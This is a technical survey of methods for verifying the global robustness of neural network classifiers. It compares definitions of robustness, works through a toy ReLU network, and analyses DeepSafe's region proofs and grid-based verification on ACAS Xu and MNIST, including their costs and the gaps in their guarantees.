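# Region-based and sampling-based analysis of the global robustness of neural networks: cost and guarantees

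## Global robustness and the kinds of guarantee

A neural network is globally robust if small changes to any input in its domain cannot greatly change its output. Most robustness research instead studies a local property, which is whether small changes to one chosen input can alter the result. Local checks are useful, but an engineer who has to vouch for a car's camera system cannot check every image beforehand, because the engineer does not know which images the car will encounter. A claim about the whole domain would cover all of them.

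Proving such a claim exactly is intractable for most networks, so researchers have developed two families of methods that need less computation. Region-based methods prove that whole regions of the input space are safe. Sampling-based methods measure robustness at individual inputs and generalise from them. Comparing the two takes care, because researchers use "globally robust" in at least four senses and attach different guarantees to it.

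### Labels, distances and the safe radius

A classifier computes one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. Its input is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The networks in this literature mostly alternate weighted sums with ReLU, the function relu(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, which means that its input space can be divided into pieces so that the network is a linear function on each piece.

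Researchers usually measure how far apart two inputs are with one of four distances. L0 counts the coordinates that differ, L1 adds up the absolute differences, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single difference. If three pixels of an image are each brightened by 0.1, the new image is at L0 distance 3 from the original, L1 distance 0.3, L2 distance about 0.17 and L∞ distance 0.1. The choice of distance affects which changes count as small. A few black pixels in a white corner are a small change in L0 and a large one in L∞, while faint noise over the whole image is the reverse.

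An adversarial example is an input that lies close to a correctly labelled one but gets a different label. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, show a handwritten 1 that their network classifies as a 3 after a slight change to the pixels. In their experiments, a change counts as small if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 20 on a scale from 0 to 255.

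A network is locally robust at an input x, within distance δ, if no input within δ of x has a different label from x. (Correctness does not come into it. A network that gives the same wrong label throughout the neighbourhood is locally robust there.) The distance from x to the nearest input with a different label is the maximum safe radius of x, in the vocabulary of Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. Bastani and colleagues call the same quantity pointwise robustness. In symbols:

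ρ(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : label(x′) ≠ label(x) }

Attacks give upper bounds on ρ(x), and proofs give lower bounds. An attack that finds a differently labelled input at distance 0.2 shows that ρ(x) ≤ 0.2, though a closer one may exist. An attack that finds nothing gives no lower bound, however long it ran. A proof that every input within 0.19 shares the label of x shows that ρ(x) ≥ 0.19.

### An example network

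A toy network makes the definitions easier to test. It takes a single number x between 0 and 1 and has three ReLUs:

h(x) = 1000 · [relu(x − 0.699) − 2·relu(x − 0.700) + relu(x − 0.701)]

The label is B when h(x) exceeds 0.5 and A otherwise. Below 0.699 all three ReLUs output zero, so h is zero. Between 0.699 and 0.700 only the first is active, and h rises from 0 to 1 with slope 1000. The second ReLU then reverses the slope, and h falls back to 0 at 0.701. Above that point the third ReLU cancels the remaining slope, so h stays at zero. Label B therefore occurs only between 0.6995 and 0.7005, which is a thousandth of the domain.

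The network gives the input 0.5 label A. Testing x = 0.7 gives label B, so the safe radius ρ(0.5) is at most 0.2. Every ReLU outputs zero between 0.31 and 0.69, so every input in that interval has label A, and ρ(0.5) is at least 0.19. The true value is 0.1995. At x = 0.7, the safe radius is only 0.0005.

### Equal labels for all close pairs

The obvious way to make local robustness global is to require it at every input:

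for all x, x′ in the domain: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ implies label(x) = label(x′)

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) give this as the general definition in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, and then restrict it. The restriction is needed because no classifier that uses two labels on a connected domain can satisfy the general definition.

To see why, suppose the domain is a box, inputs a and b have different labels A and B, and the condition holds for some δ above zero, however small. A straight line from a to b can be divided into finitely many steps no longer than δ (‖a − b‖/δ, rounded up, is enough). Each step joins two inputs within δ of each other, so the label cannot change on any step. Then b must also have label A, which is a contradiction. (Under L0 distance, with at least one coordinate free to change, the path changes one coordinate at a time.)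 The same argument works on any connected domain, meaning one that does not split into separated parts, because a chain of short steps links any two of its points.

Every two-label classifier on [0, 1], whether or not it is a neural network, has a pair of very close inputs with different labels, so better training cannot eliminate such pairs. In the example network, 0.6995 has label A and 0.69951 has label B.

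The condition can hold on a disconnected domain. Athavale and colleagues describe two fairness verifiers that partition the inputs by categorical features and compare only inputs within the same part. The condition then holds only if the label never changes with the continuous features alone, so this approach does not help with images, where all features are continuous.

### Bounded output change

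Another definition drops labels and bounds the scores. For a network F with input domain X, the j-th output is (δ, ε)-globally robust if

for all x, x′ in X: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ implies |F_j(x) − F_j(x′)| ≤ ε

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) use this definition in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* and credit it to the 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues on Reluplex, a verifier built on SMT solving (a technique for deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution). The definition is still in use. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, but swap the letters, so that ε is the input change and δ is the output change.

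The walk from a to b does not contradict this definition, because the output can cross the threshold in small steps. Any network with a finite Lipschitz constant K, the largest ratio of output change to input change, satisfies the definition with ε = Kδ. The example network has K = 1000, so moving x by 0.0001 moves h by at most 0.1, but moving x by 0.001 can move h by 1, its whole range. The interesting question is therefore how small ε can be for a given δ, which is the problem Wang and colleagues study.

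Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that people want a classifier to keep the same label, and a bound on output change does not capture this. There is some evidence that a network can do well by one measure and badly by the other. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared local versions of both properties, one test image at a time. They trained a network on pictures of clothing with a Lipschitz constraint and then ran a verifier on it. The bound on output change held for around 100% of the test images, but the same-label property held for only around 34%. On traffic signs the figures were 97% and 4.5%. Their same-label property requires the true label, so misclassification accounts for part of the gap.

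A bound on output change does guarantee that the label stays the same, but only for inputs on which the network is confident enough. If no score changes by more than ε, the gap between two scores changes by at most 2ε, so an input whose top score leads by more than 2ε keeps its label.

### Equal labels for confident inputs

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen build that restriction into the definition. They measure confidence as the score of the chosen label minus the highest score of any other label. A classifier is globally robust at confidence level τ if no permitted change alters the label of any input whose confidence is at least τ, and they look for the smallest such τ. Athavale and colleagues (2024) use a very similar definition, but first apply softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive numbers adding up to 1, and take the largest of these as the confidence.

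The label still has to change somewhere on the walk from a to b, but the definition rules out a single step of length δ from a confident input to one with a different label. Whether a network meets the definition therefore depends on the width of the uncertain band around each boundary.

In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition is still too strict. A change from a high-confidence "dog" to a low-confidence "cat" does not harm a user who discards low-confidence answers. Their symmetric version forbids only pairs of close inputs that the network labels differently, with high confidence in both labels.

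The example network shows how much difference this makes. Suppose label A has the constant score 0.5, label B has the score h(x), and inputs can change by up to δ = 0.0005. The confidence is then |h(x) − 0.5|, which is at most 0.5.

- Under the one-sided definition, the network fails at every confidence level it can reach. Its most confident B input, 0.7, moves to 0.6995 and gets label A.
- Under the symmetric definition, it passes for confidence above 0.25. Confident A inputs then lie below 0.69925 or above 0.70075, confident B inputs lie between 0.69975 and 0.70025, and the gap between them is 0.0005, with the endpoints excluded.

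If δ increases to 0.001, the symmetric version also fails, because 0.699 and 0.700 have opposite labels, each with the full confidence of 0.5.

All of these confidence-based definitions can be satisfied vacuously. If τ is 0.6 in the example, the network passes for any δ, because no input reaches that confidence. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 paper. As a light check, they looked for actual inputs that reach the required confidence and found some on every benchmark except ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. A certificate of this kind seems much more useful when it comes with an input that reaches the required confidence.

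### Average safe radius

Ruan and colleagues define global robustness differently, as the expected maximum safe radius over a finite test set whose members they treat as independent draws from the data distribution. Bastani and colleagues also start from a data distribution and the safe radius at each input, but they measure how often the radius is at or below a threshold and its average value in those cases.

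The average safe radius is "global" in the sense that it covers many inputs, but it can be large even when the smallest safe radius is tiny. Suppose the inputs to the example network are uniformly distributed on [0, 1]. Inputs to the left of the spike contribute 0.6995²/2, or about 0.245, to the average, inputs to the right contribute 0.2995²/2, or about 0.045, and those inside the spike contribute almost nothing. The average safe radius is therefore about 0.29, close to a third of the domain, yet at x = 0.7 a change of 0.0005 is enough to flip the label.

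An average over data, on the other hand, covers only the kinds of input that occur in practice. The other three definitions cover the whole domain, which for images is nearly all meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge that their property includes this noise. Restricting it to meaningful images would require a formal description of which images are meaningful, and generally nobody has one. A network may therefore fail a whole-domain test because of inputs that no camera will ever produce.

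### Deterministic and statistical guarantees

Whichever definition is used, a method can give a deterministic or a statistical guarantee. A deterministic guarantee proves, with certainty, a statement about every input in a stated set. For the example network, one such statement is "every input between 0 and 0.69 has label A." A statistical guarantee bounds the failure rate under a stated input distribution, with a stated confidence. An example is "with 99% confidence, fewer than 1% of inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1] can change label under a change of 0.001."

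That bound happens to be correct for the example network, where the inputs that can change label lie between 0.6985 and 0.7015, which is 0.3% of the domain. The bound is also compatible with the spike. The 99% describes the sampling procedure, which has at most a 1% chance of producing a wrong bound. It does not measure the network's confidence in a label.

Verification researchers also ask whether a method is sound and whether it is complete. A sound method never declares a property proved when it is false. A complete method, given enough time, always decides whether the property holds. Practical verifiers are often sound but not complete, so *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) models a verifier as a function that returns one of three outcomes, namely proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive.

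Here is how the inconclusive outcome arises. Suppose a simple verifier wants to show that the example network gives label A everywhere between 0.71 and 0.80, and bounds each ReLU separately. The first outputs something between 0.011 and 0.101, the second between 0.010 and 0.100, the third between 0.009 and 0.099. Combining the worst cases, the verifier concludes that h might be as high as

1000 · (0.101 − 2·0.010 + 0.099) = 180

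The true value of h is 0 throughout because the three ReLUs rise together and cancel. Bounding them one at a time ignores this cancellation, so the resulting bound of 180 is correct but too loose for the verifier to exclude label B. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) illustrates the same failure for a single input, where the over-approximation crosses the true decision boundary and the verifier therefore reports the input as non-robust. The number of inputs that an incomplete verifier certifies will therefore probably be lower than the number that are robust.

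Two remedies are standard. If the verifier proposes a specific counterexample, one can run the network on it and see whether the violation is real, as Fukuda and colleagues explain. If it turns out to be a false alarm, one can split the problem into smaller cases, where the bounds are tighter, and try each again. In the example the bound on h is 2000 times the width of the interval, so 360 pieces of width 0.00025 bring it down to 0.5 on every piece, and label A then follows everywhere. (Fukuda and colleagues split on the behaviour of neurons inside the network rather than on the input, and their method remains incomplete.)

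*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states that, for local robustness, complete verifiers take exponential time and incomplete ones lose too much precision on deep networks. Global robustness is even harder to verify because a counterexample is a pair of inputs, so the verifier has to reason about two runs of the network at once.

Soundness also has a limit, because the proofs usually concern a function on real numbers, while a deployed network computes with rounded floating-point numbers. A proof about the theoretical network does not automatically hold for its floating-point computation, so *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes between them.

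### How Wang and colleagues sort the earlier methods

Wang and colleagues divide earlier work on global robustness into four groups. Exact methods compute the true answer but require too much computation to be practical beyond small networks. Dataset-based methods certify local robustness at each item of a dataset and report the worst case or the average. Sampling-based methods evaluate local robustness at randomly drawn inputs and give a probabilistic result. Region-based methods divide the input space into regions and certify that all inputs in a region have the same label. According to Wang and colleagues, none of the last three provides a deterministic guarantee for the whole domain of a realistic network.

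The papers cited in each group are more informative than the group names. The exact group contains the Reluplex paper, a 2017 paper by Cheng and colleagues that uses mixed-integer linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers), and a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on a relative of decision trees. The other groups are very small, and one short 2019 paper by Mangal, Nori and Orso appears in two of them. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use only two groups, "precise" and "sampling-based", and divide the methods differently.

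| Work | Group in Wang and colleagues | Group in Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, 2017 (Reluplex) | exact | precise |
| Bastani and colleagues | dataset-based | sampling-based |
| Ruan and colleagues | dataset-based | sampling-based |
| Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019 | sampling-based and region-based | sampling-based |
| Gopinath and colleagues, 2018 (DeepSafe) | region-based | in neither group |

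Criticism of "sampling-based methods" in the 2022 paper applies only to Mangal, Nori and Orso, while in the 2024 paper it also covers Bastani and Ruan. The wider use of the term seems better for judging guarantees, because a test set is a finite sample whether someone collected it or a program drew it at random, and inputs outside it remain unchecked. The narrower use does, however, distinguish certifying every item of a fixed dataset, which yields a deterministic statement about those items, from drawing inputs at random, which yields a statement about a distribution.

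## How DeepSafe clusters data and proves regions safe

A verifier such as Reluplex can prove that every input in a region gets the same label, but someone has to choose the region first. An arbitrary ball or box may cross a boundary where the label ought to change, so a counterexample there would not be a network error. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) therefore chooses regions from data. If many known inputs with the same label lie close together, the inputs between them should probably have that label too. DeepSafe groups labelled inputs into clusters, takes the core of each cluster as a candidate region, and runs Reluplex on it.

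### Clustering until each cluster has one label

The clustering is based on k-means, a standard algorithm that divides data points into k clusters. It starts with k random points as centres, assigns each data point to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the mean of the data points assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until no data point changes cluster. The final centre of a cluster is called its centroid.

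Because k-means ignores labels, its clusters often contain points with different labels. Gopinath and colleagues first run it with k equal to the number of labels in the data. They then rerun it on each mixed cluster, with k equal to the number of labels in that cluster, until every cluster has only one label. In their illustration, the data are stars and circles on a plane. The first run produces two mixed clusters, and further splitting produces three clusters of stars and two of circles.

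The data include every input with a known label, including those in the training, validation and test sets. If no such data are available, Gopinath and colleagues suggest generating random inputs, labelling them with the network, and asking the user to check the labels.

DeepSafe then turns each cluster into a ball around its centroid. Gopinath and colleagues set the radius to r, the average distance from the centroid to the cluster's data points, instead of the maximum distance. A ball with the maximum radius would contain the whole cluster, but its outer parts might hold few data points and some inputs that should have another label. The smaller radius also reduces the overlap between clusters with different labels, where the correct label would be unclear.

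Finally, DeepSafe ranks the clusters by density, defined as n/r for a cluster of n data points and radius r, and sets aside the sparse ones. It argues that little justifies a change of label in the middle of a dense cluster. However, n/r divides by the radius rather than the volume, so it favours clusters with many members. A cluster of 1,000 inputs with r = 0.5 has density 2,000 and outranks a cluster of 100 inputs with r = 0.1, which has density 1,000. In five dimensions, the smaller cluster has about 300 times as many inputs per unit of volume.

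The example network shows how these steps fit together. Suppose the data are the eleven inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, labelled by the network, so that 0.7 has label B and the rest have label A. One possible run of k-means separates the inputs up to 0.5 from those above. The upper cluster is mixed, so it splits into {0.6, 0.7} and {0.8, 0.9, 1}, and {0.6, 0.7} splits again into two single inputs. Two clusters with more than one input remain:

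- {0, …, 0.5} has centroid 0.25 and average distance 0.15, so its region runs from 0.10 to 0.40.
- {0.8, 0.9, 1} has centroid 0.9 and average distance 0.067, so its region runs from about 0.83 to 0.97.

Both regions are safe, and together they fill 43% of the domain. The spike of label B lies outside both.

If the data are instead the ten inputs 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, every label is A, so there is only one cluster. Its centroid is 0.5 and the average distance to it is 0.25, which gives a region from 0.25 to 0.75. That region contains the spike, so Reluplex would return a counterexample such as 0.7. Testing only the data points would have missed the spike because none of them lies in it.

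### One query per wrong label

Suppose a cluster has centroid cen, radius r and label l. For every other label l′, Reluplex tries to solve the following query:

∃x: ‖x − cen‖₁ ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l)

The subscript 1 stands for L1 distance. A solution is an input in the region for which l′ scores at least as high as l. If there is no solution, the network never chooses l′ anywhere in the region, and Gopinath and colleagues call the region safe with respect to l′. If none of the queries for the wrong labels has a solution, every input in the region gets label l, and the region is completely safe. (In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, so the comparison has to be reversed.)

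Checking each label separately lets DeepSafe prove targeted robustness, meaning that no input in the region gets one particular wrong label. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a car that classifies traffic lights. Its designers may want proof that the network never confuses red and green, but may tolerate it mistaking green for yellow. A region that is not completely safe can still be safe against the dangerous mistakes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen later extended this idea to the whole domain. In their targeted version of global robustness, for example, a permitted change to an image confidently classified as a dog may change the label to cat but not to truck.

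The query is stricter than targeted robustness requires. Suppose an image in a "green" region scores 5 for yellow, 3 for red and 2 for green. The query for red has a solution because red scores higher than green, but the network classifies the image as yellow. A region can therefore fail the query for red even if the network never classifies an image there as red. When the query has no solution, the proof of targeted robustness is still valid.

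The order of the queries also affects the running time, because Reluplex usually finds a solution faster than it proves that none exists. Gopinath and colleagues therefore start with the wrong label that has the highest score at the centroid, since it seems the most likely to overtake l.

### Why small regions are easier to solve

Reluplex treats the network's weighted sums as linear constraints and solves them with a version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for such constraints. The ReLUs are harder to handle because each has two cases, active (it passes its input through unchanged) and inactive (it outputs zero). Reluplex postpones choosing a case for as long as possible, because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. The lecture slides *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* give a theoretical maximum of 2^300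 combinations for a network of 300 neurons.

In a small region, many ReLUs are either always active or always inactive. DeepSafe calculates the lowest and highest value of each input variable within the cluster and passes these limits to Reluplex, which derives limits on the values that reach each ReLU. If those values are always positive in the region, a linear expression can replace the ReLU, and if they are always negative, zero can replace it. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear on the region, so only linear constraints remain.

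Between 0.71 and 0.80, for example, all three ReLUs in the example network are active. Replacing them with linear expressions gives

h(x) = 1000 · [(x − 0.699) − 2(x − 0.700) + (x − 0.701)] = 0

The simple verifier in the previous section could only show that h was at most 180 on this interval. Between 0.6 and 0.8, by contrast, none of the three ReLUs is fixed, so the solver has to consider different cases.

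Some later work defines regions by which ReLUs are active. *SafeDNN*, a NASA talk by DeepSafe co-author Pasareanu, describes how her group starts from the pattern of active and inactive neurons on an input and relaxes it into a rule that implies a label. If the pattern fixes every neuron up to some layer, the inputs that share it form a convex region. A pattern in a middle layer can also split a long proof into two shorter ones. One shows that the inputs in question produce the pattern, and the other shows that the pattern implies the desired output. Pasareanu reports that this let the group check a property after the undivided proof had timed out.

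DeepSafe's queries can also run in parallel, because each combination of cluster and wrong label is a separate problem.

### Results on ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft is near. Each of its 45 networks takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and selects either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Gopinath and colleagues tested one of the networks on 2,662,704 labelled inputs.

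According to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), domain experts supplied important values for each of the five dimensions, and the researchers combined them in every possible way to produce these inputs. They then ran the network on the inputs and verified its advisories. The data therefore form a grid, and the network presumably gave the right answer at every grid point, so any counterexample would lie between grid points.

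Clustering by L2 distance produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input and 146 with a single input. Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters for up to 12 hours each.

| Outcome in the 2017 preprint | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Safe against every wrong label | 18 |
| Safe against some wrong labels, time ran out on the others | 9 |
| Time ran out without any result | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |
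| Not accounted for | 4 |

The reported outcomes cover only 36 of the 40 clusters checked, and Gopinath and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other four. The 18 safe regions make up 45% of the clusters checked but only 0.25% of the multi-input clusters. Since the clusters checked were the densest, the 45% may not hold for the rest.

The six clusters with counterexamples needed a closer look, because an input can satisfy the query without being a plausible flight situation. The network's developers advised that a counterexample should share its heading angle and both speeds with nearby inputs that the network labels correctly. Gopinath and colleagues then searched two slices of each cluster, fixing those three values first at the centroid's values and then at the most common combination in the cluster. They found counterexamples on the slices of four clusters and none on the slices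 of the other two. (Those two regions are still not completely safe, because the original counterexamples remain.)

Some of the mistakes look serious, such as a strong left turn where a strong right turn was correct. The experts confirmed that these were valid counterexamples but considered them short-range or borderline cases that were not especially important.

The preprint also seems to misstate the size of the network. It gives 8 hidden layers of 300 ReLUs each, or 2,400 in total. Păsăreanu and colleagues give 6 hidden layers and 300 ReLUs in total, as does the 2017 Reluplex paper. The smaller figure is almost certainly right, and the "8" may include the input and output layers. The difference matters for judging the method's running time, because the 12-hour limits applied to a network with an eighth of the stated number of ReLUs.

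In the abstract of the conference version, *DeepSafe*, published in October 2018, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues claim "many" safe regions, where the preprint's abstract has "multiple". Writing in the same month, Păsăreanu and colleagues report 177 regions with proofs for ACAS Xu, of which 125 were completely safe and 52 were safe against particular labels. These figures are better to quote than the preprint's 18 and 9 because they are more recent and two of the three authors also worked on DeepSafe. However, they do not replace the preprint's success rate, because Păsăreanu and colleagues do not say how many regions they tried.

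A region is judged "not safe" whether it contains one bad input or thousands. *Verification of DNN for sUAS CA* (Irfan, 2020), a talk on collision avoidance for small unmanned aircraft, presents a method that measures the degree of robustness instead. Like DeepSafe, it groups neighbouring training points with the same label, but it then divides each group into boxes and computes how much of each box's volume is robust.

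### Results on MNIST

The method was much less successful on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so the input space has 784 dimensions instead of five. Gopinath and colleagues clustered the 60,000 training images by L1 distance because they considered it more meaningful than L2 in high dimensions. This produced 4,524 clusters with more than one image and 3,029 with a single image. A single-image cluster has radius zero, so Reluplex has no region to check.

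Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex on the ten densest clusters, again with a 12-hour limit for each, and none was completely safe. For eight of them, Reluplex found a counterexample for every wrong label. For the two densest, it found one for every wrong label except the label that scored lowest at the centroid. They do not make clear whether Reluplex proved safety against that last label or ran out of time. They say the results are unsurprising because MNIST networks were already known to be easy to fool.

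The many single-image clusters suggest a problem with clustering by pixels. Gopinath and colleagues say that the data may be too thin in some places, in which case the developers could collect more and retrain the network, or that irrelevant pixels may dominate the distances, so that k-means keeps mixing labels and has to split again. In the second case, they suggest that clustering on fewer, more meaningful features from a later layer may work better.

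Proofs of targeted robustness don't always take this long. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) report that they certified targeted safe regions for ACAS Xu in a single forward pass (one run of the network), while earlier methods based on formal verification took hours even on smaller networks. Their approach uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores to check that one label's lead is too large for the other to overtake within a given distance. When the lead is too small, the network gives an additional output that means "rejected".

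This speed depends on training the network for the check, while DeepSafe can examine an existing network. The Lipschitz bound can also be loose, so the network may reject robust inputs.

### What a safe verdict covers

When Reluplex proves a region completely safe, the guarantee is deterministic and covers every input in the region. In an ACAS Xu example from Păsăreanu and colleagues, with all five inputs normalised, every point within L1 distance 0.28 of (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) gets the label "clear of conflict". One coordinate can move by the full 0.28 if the others stay fixed, but if all five move equally, each can move by only 0.056.

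A safe region also gives a lower bound on the safe radius of each input inside it. An input at distance d from the centroid is at least r − d from the region's edge, so its safe radius in L1 distance is at least r − d. The centroid in the example has a safe radius of at least 0.28. The bound is much smaller for most inputs, because in five dimensions half of a ball's volume lies in the outer 13% of its radius. For that half of the region, the bound is below 0.037, though the true safe radius may be larger.

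The checked region is also much smaller than the original cluster. Reluplex can represent L1 distance, which is piecewise linear, but not L2 distance, which involves squares. For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues therefore formed the clusters with L2 and verified them with L1, keeping the same radius. They justify this in the preprint by stating that L1 distance is never greater than L2 distance. In fact, L1 distance is never less than L2 distance. For example, a move of 3 along one axis and 4 along another has L1 length 7 and L2 length 5. The correct inequality is the one they need, because it places the L1 ball inside the L2 ball. Any counterexample in the L1 ball therefore lies in the cluster, but a proof covers only the L1 ball, as they acknowledge.

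In five dimensions, the L1 ball of radius r has volume (2r)⁵/120, or about 0.27r⁵, while the L2 ball has volume 8π²r⁵/15, or about 5.26r⁵. The proof therefore covers about 5% of the shrunken L2 ball and an even smaller share of the original ball. If a cluster's inputs filled a five-dimensional ball evenly, their average distance from the centre would be 5/6 of the maximum. Shrinking the radius to that average would leave 40% of the original volume, and the L1 ball inside would have 2%, so about 98% of the cluster's inputs would lie outside the region that Reluplex checked. Real clusters are not evenly filled, so the true share could be higher or lower. MNIST does not have this mismatch, because the clustering there already used L1.

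Reluplex proves only how the network labels inputs in the checked region, and those labels could all be wrong. DeepSafe assumes that all inputs within r of the centroid have the same true label as the cluster. An input's correct label does not depend on the network's answer, so this assumption does not follow from showing that the network assigns label l throughout a safe region, although Gopinath and colleagues write in the preprint that it does. The 2018 abstract has the same problem where it describes all inputs in a safe region as "guaranteed to be classified correctly," which is true only if the assumption holds.

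Gopinath and colleagues discuss how the hypothesis could fail. If the training data are unrepresentative, the cluster's label may match the network's but be wrong for part of the region, and DeepSafe will then report the region as safe. A reported counterexample may also be an input whose correct label differs from the cluster's. Images seem especially vulnerable to this. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an L1 region of radius 10 allows ten pixels to change from black to white, and ten well-placed pixels might be enough to make a 3 look like an 8. They checked the MNIST counterexamples by viewing them as images.

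### The gaps between regions

DeepSafe proves nothing about inputs outside the regions it checks, including those in the outer parts of every cluster, in the sparse clusters, and between clusters. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that robustness in one set of neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in others. In the first run on the example network, DeepSafe would correctly report two safe regions but leave the spike at 0.7 unchecked.

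Gopinath and colleagues defend leaving out some of this space. They argue that it often makes little sense to search for counterexamples between clusters with different labels, because the label has to change somewhere and a change there is probably legitimate.

This is a good reason not to count every change of label as an error, but it does not show that the gaps are harmless. A gap can contain both a legitimate boundary and an error some distance away, and DeepSafe cannot distinguish the two without examining the gap. It leaves some areas near the edges of clusters unchecked. Data are sparse there, and Gopinath and colleagues suggest in their plans for future work that the network may be inaccurate in these areas and that checking them could find many adversarial examples.

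One way to handle inputs outside the safe regions is to treat the regions as conditions of use. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a run-time guard that detects when an input falls outside the proved regions and triggers a fail-safe action. The guard only has to compare the input's distance from each centroid with the corresponding radius. Guidance from the University of York also suggests using safe regions as guards, or giving them to a safety controller in a searchable form as a measure of confidence in the network's answers.

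The regions can then support a proof about a larger system. Păsăreanu and colleagues use the example of a car that must stop for a red light. Engineers prove separately that the car stops within three seconds whenever the network classifies the light as red, and that the network does so for every image in certain regions. Together, the two proofs show that the car stops for every image in those regions. For any other image, safety depends on the fail-safe action, and a guard with few proved regions would have to trigger it often.

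## Why dividing the whole input space is expensive

An engineer can build a safety argument that works around the gaps between DeepSafe's regions, but a deterministic claim about the whole domain requires regions that include every input. The verifier must reach a verdict on each region, because an undecided region could contain a counterexample. The method must also account for pairs of close inputs that lie in different regions, since a proof about one region covers only pairs of inputs inside it.

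Suppose the example network's input range, [0, 1], is divided into ten equal intervals. All three ReLUs are inactive on the six intervals up to 0.6 and active on the two from 0.8 upwards. The network is therefore linear on each of these eight intervals, and h is 0 throughout, so the label is A. The other two intervals meet at 0.7, which has label B, so each contains a counterexample.

Finer intervals would shrink the undecided part but never remove it, because any two-label classifier on a connected domain gives different labels to some very close inputs. A method that requires one label per region can therefore prove only some regions. To prove a claim about every pair of inputs, it has to bound the scores instead, or exempt inputs near the decision boundary.

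The computation needed for either result depends on how the method divides the domain. It can use a fixed grid, split regions only where necessary, or follow the network's linear pieces.

### A fixed grid

A grid cuts the range of each input into k equal parts, which gives k^d boxes for d inputs. Ten parts per axis make 100,000 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, even two parts per axis make 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236. These boxes would also be too coarse to be useful, because each pixel could still vary over half its brightness range.

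A grid is practical in five dimensions. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for the 2026 release of MATLAB, divides each axis into 12 parts, which gives 248,832 boxes. Each box spans about 5,000 feet of distance, 30 degrees of each angle and roughly 100 feet per second of each speed. The program takes the network's label at the centre of a box and tries to prove that the whole box has the same label. It processed all the boxes in 16.1 seconds and succeeded for 88,334 of them, or 35.5%. It found no violations and left the other 160,498 boxes undecided.

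Every box it proved has the label "clear of conflict". The run therefore established nothing about the situations in which the network recommends a turn, which are probably the ones that matter most for safety. An undecided box may contain a real boundary, or the verifier's bounds may simply be too loose. Smaller boxes help in both cases, but doubling the number of parts per axis multiplies the number of boxes by 32. (MathWorks describes the cost as exponential in the number of parts per axis. Strictly, it grows as the fifth power of that number and exponentially in the number of inputs.)

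The times below are estimates based on the speed of this run, about 15,000 boxes per second on one small network. Larger networks would take longer per box.

| Inputs | Parts per axis | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 7 seconds |
| 8 | 10 | 10^8 | 1.9 hours |
| 10 | 10 | 10^10 | 7.7 days |
| 12 | 10 | 10^12 | 2.1 years |
| 784 | 2 | about 10^236 | about 10^224 years |

### Pairs that straddle two regions

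Suppose we want to use the ten intervals to prove that no change of 0.001 alters the label. The inputs 0.4995 and 0.5005 lie in different intervals, but both intervals have label A, so this pair is safe. The inputs 0.5995 and 0.6005 cannot be proven safe because 0.6005 lies in an undecided interval. The proof therefore covers only inputs up to 0.599 and from 0.801 upward, which is 79.8% of the domain instead of 80%.

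This loss is small in one dimension but grows quickly with the number of input dimensions. If the permitted change is a twentieth of a box's width, the inputs at least that far from every face make up 90% of an interval, 59% of a five-dimensional box, and about 10^−36 of a 784-dimensional box. In high dimensions, a permitted change can therefore move almost every input into a neighbouring box.

MathWorks proposes overlapping grids for the version of the problem that bounds scores. It shifts the original grid by half a box along every combination of axes, which makes 2^5 = 32 grids. Any two inputs no more than half a box apart on each axis then share a box in at least one grid. About 6.4 million boxes remain after removing those that extend outside the domain. Bounding the network's outputs on all of them took 480.7 seconds, compared with 28.3 seconds for the single grid.

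Both runs gave the same bound of about 206,000 on how much any output varies within a box. The results may match because the printed code appears to shift the grid by a whole box instead of half a box, which only reproduces boxes from the original grid. If so, the extra grids add nothing, and the bound does not cover pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between boxes.

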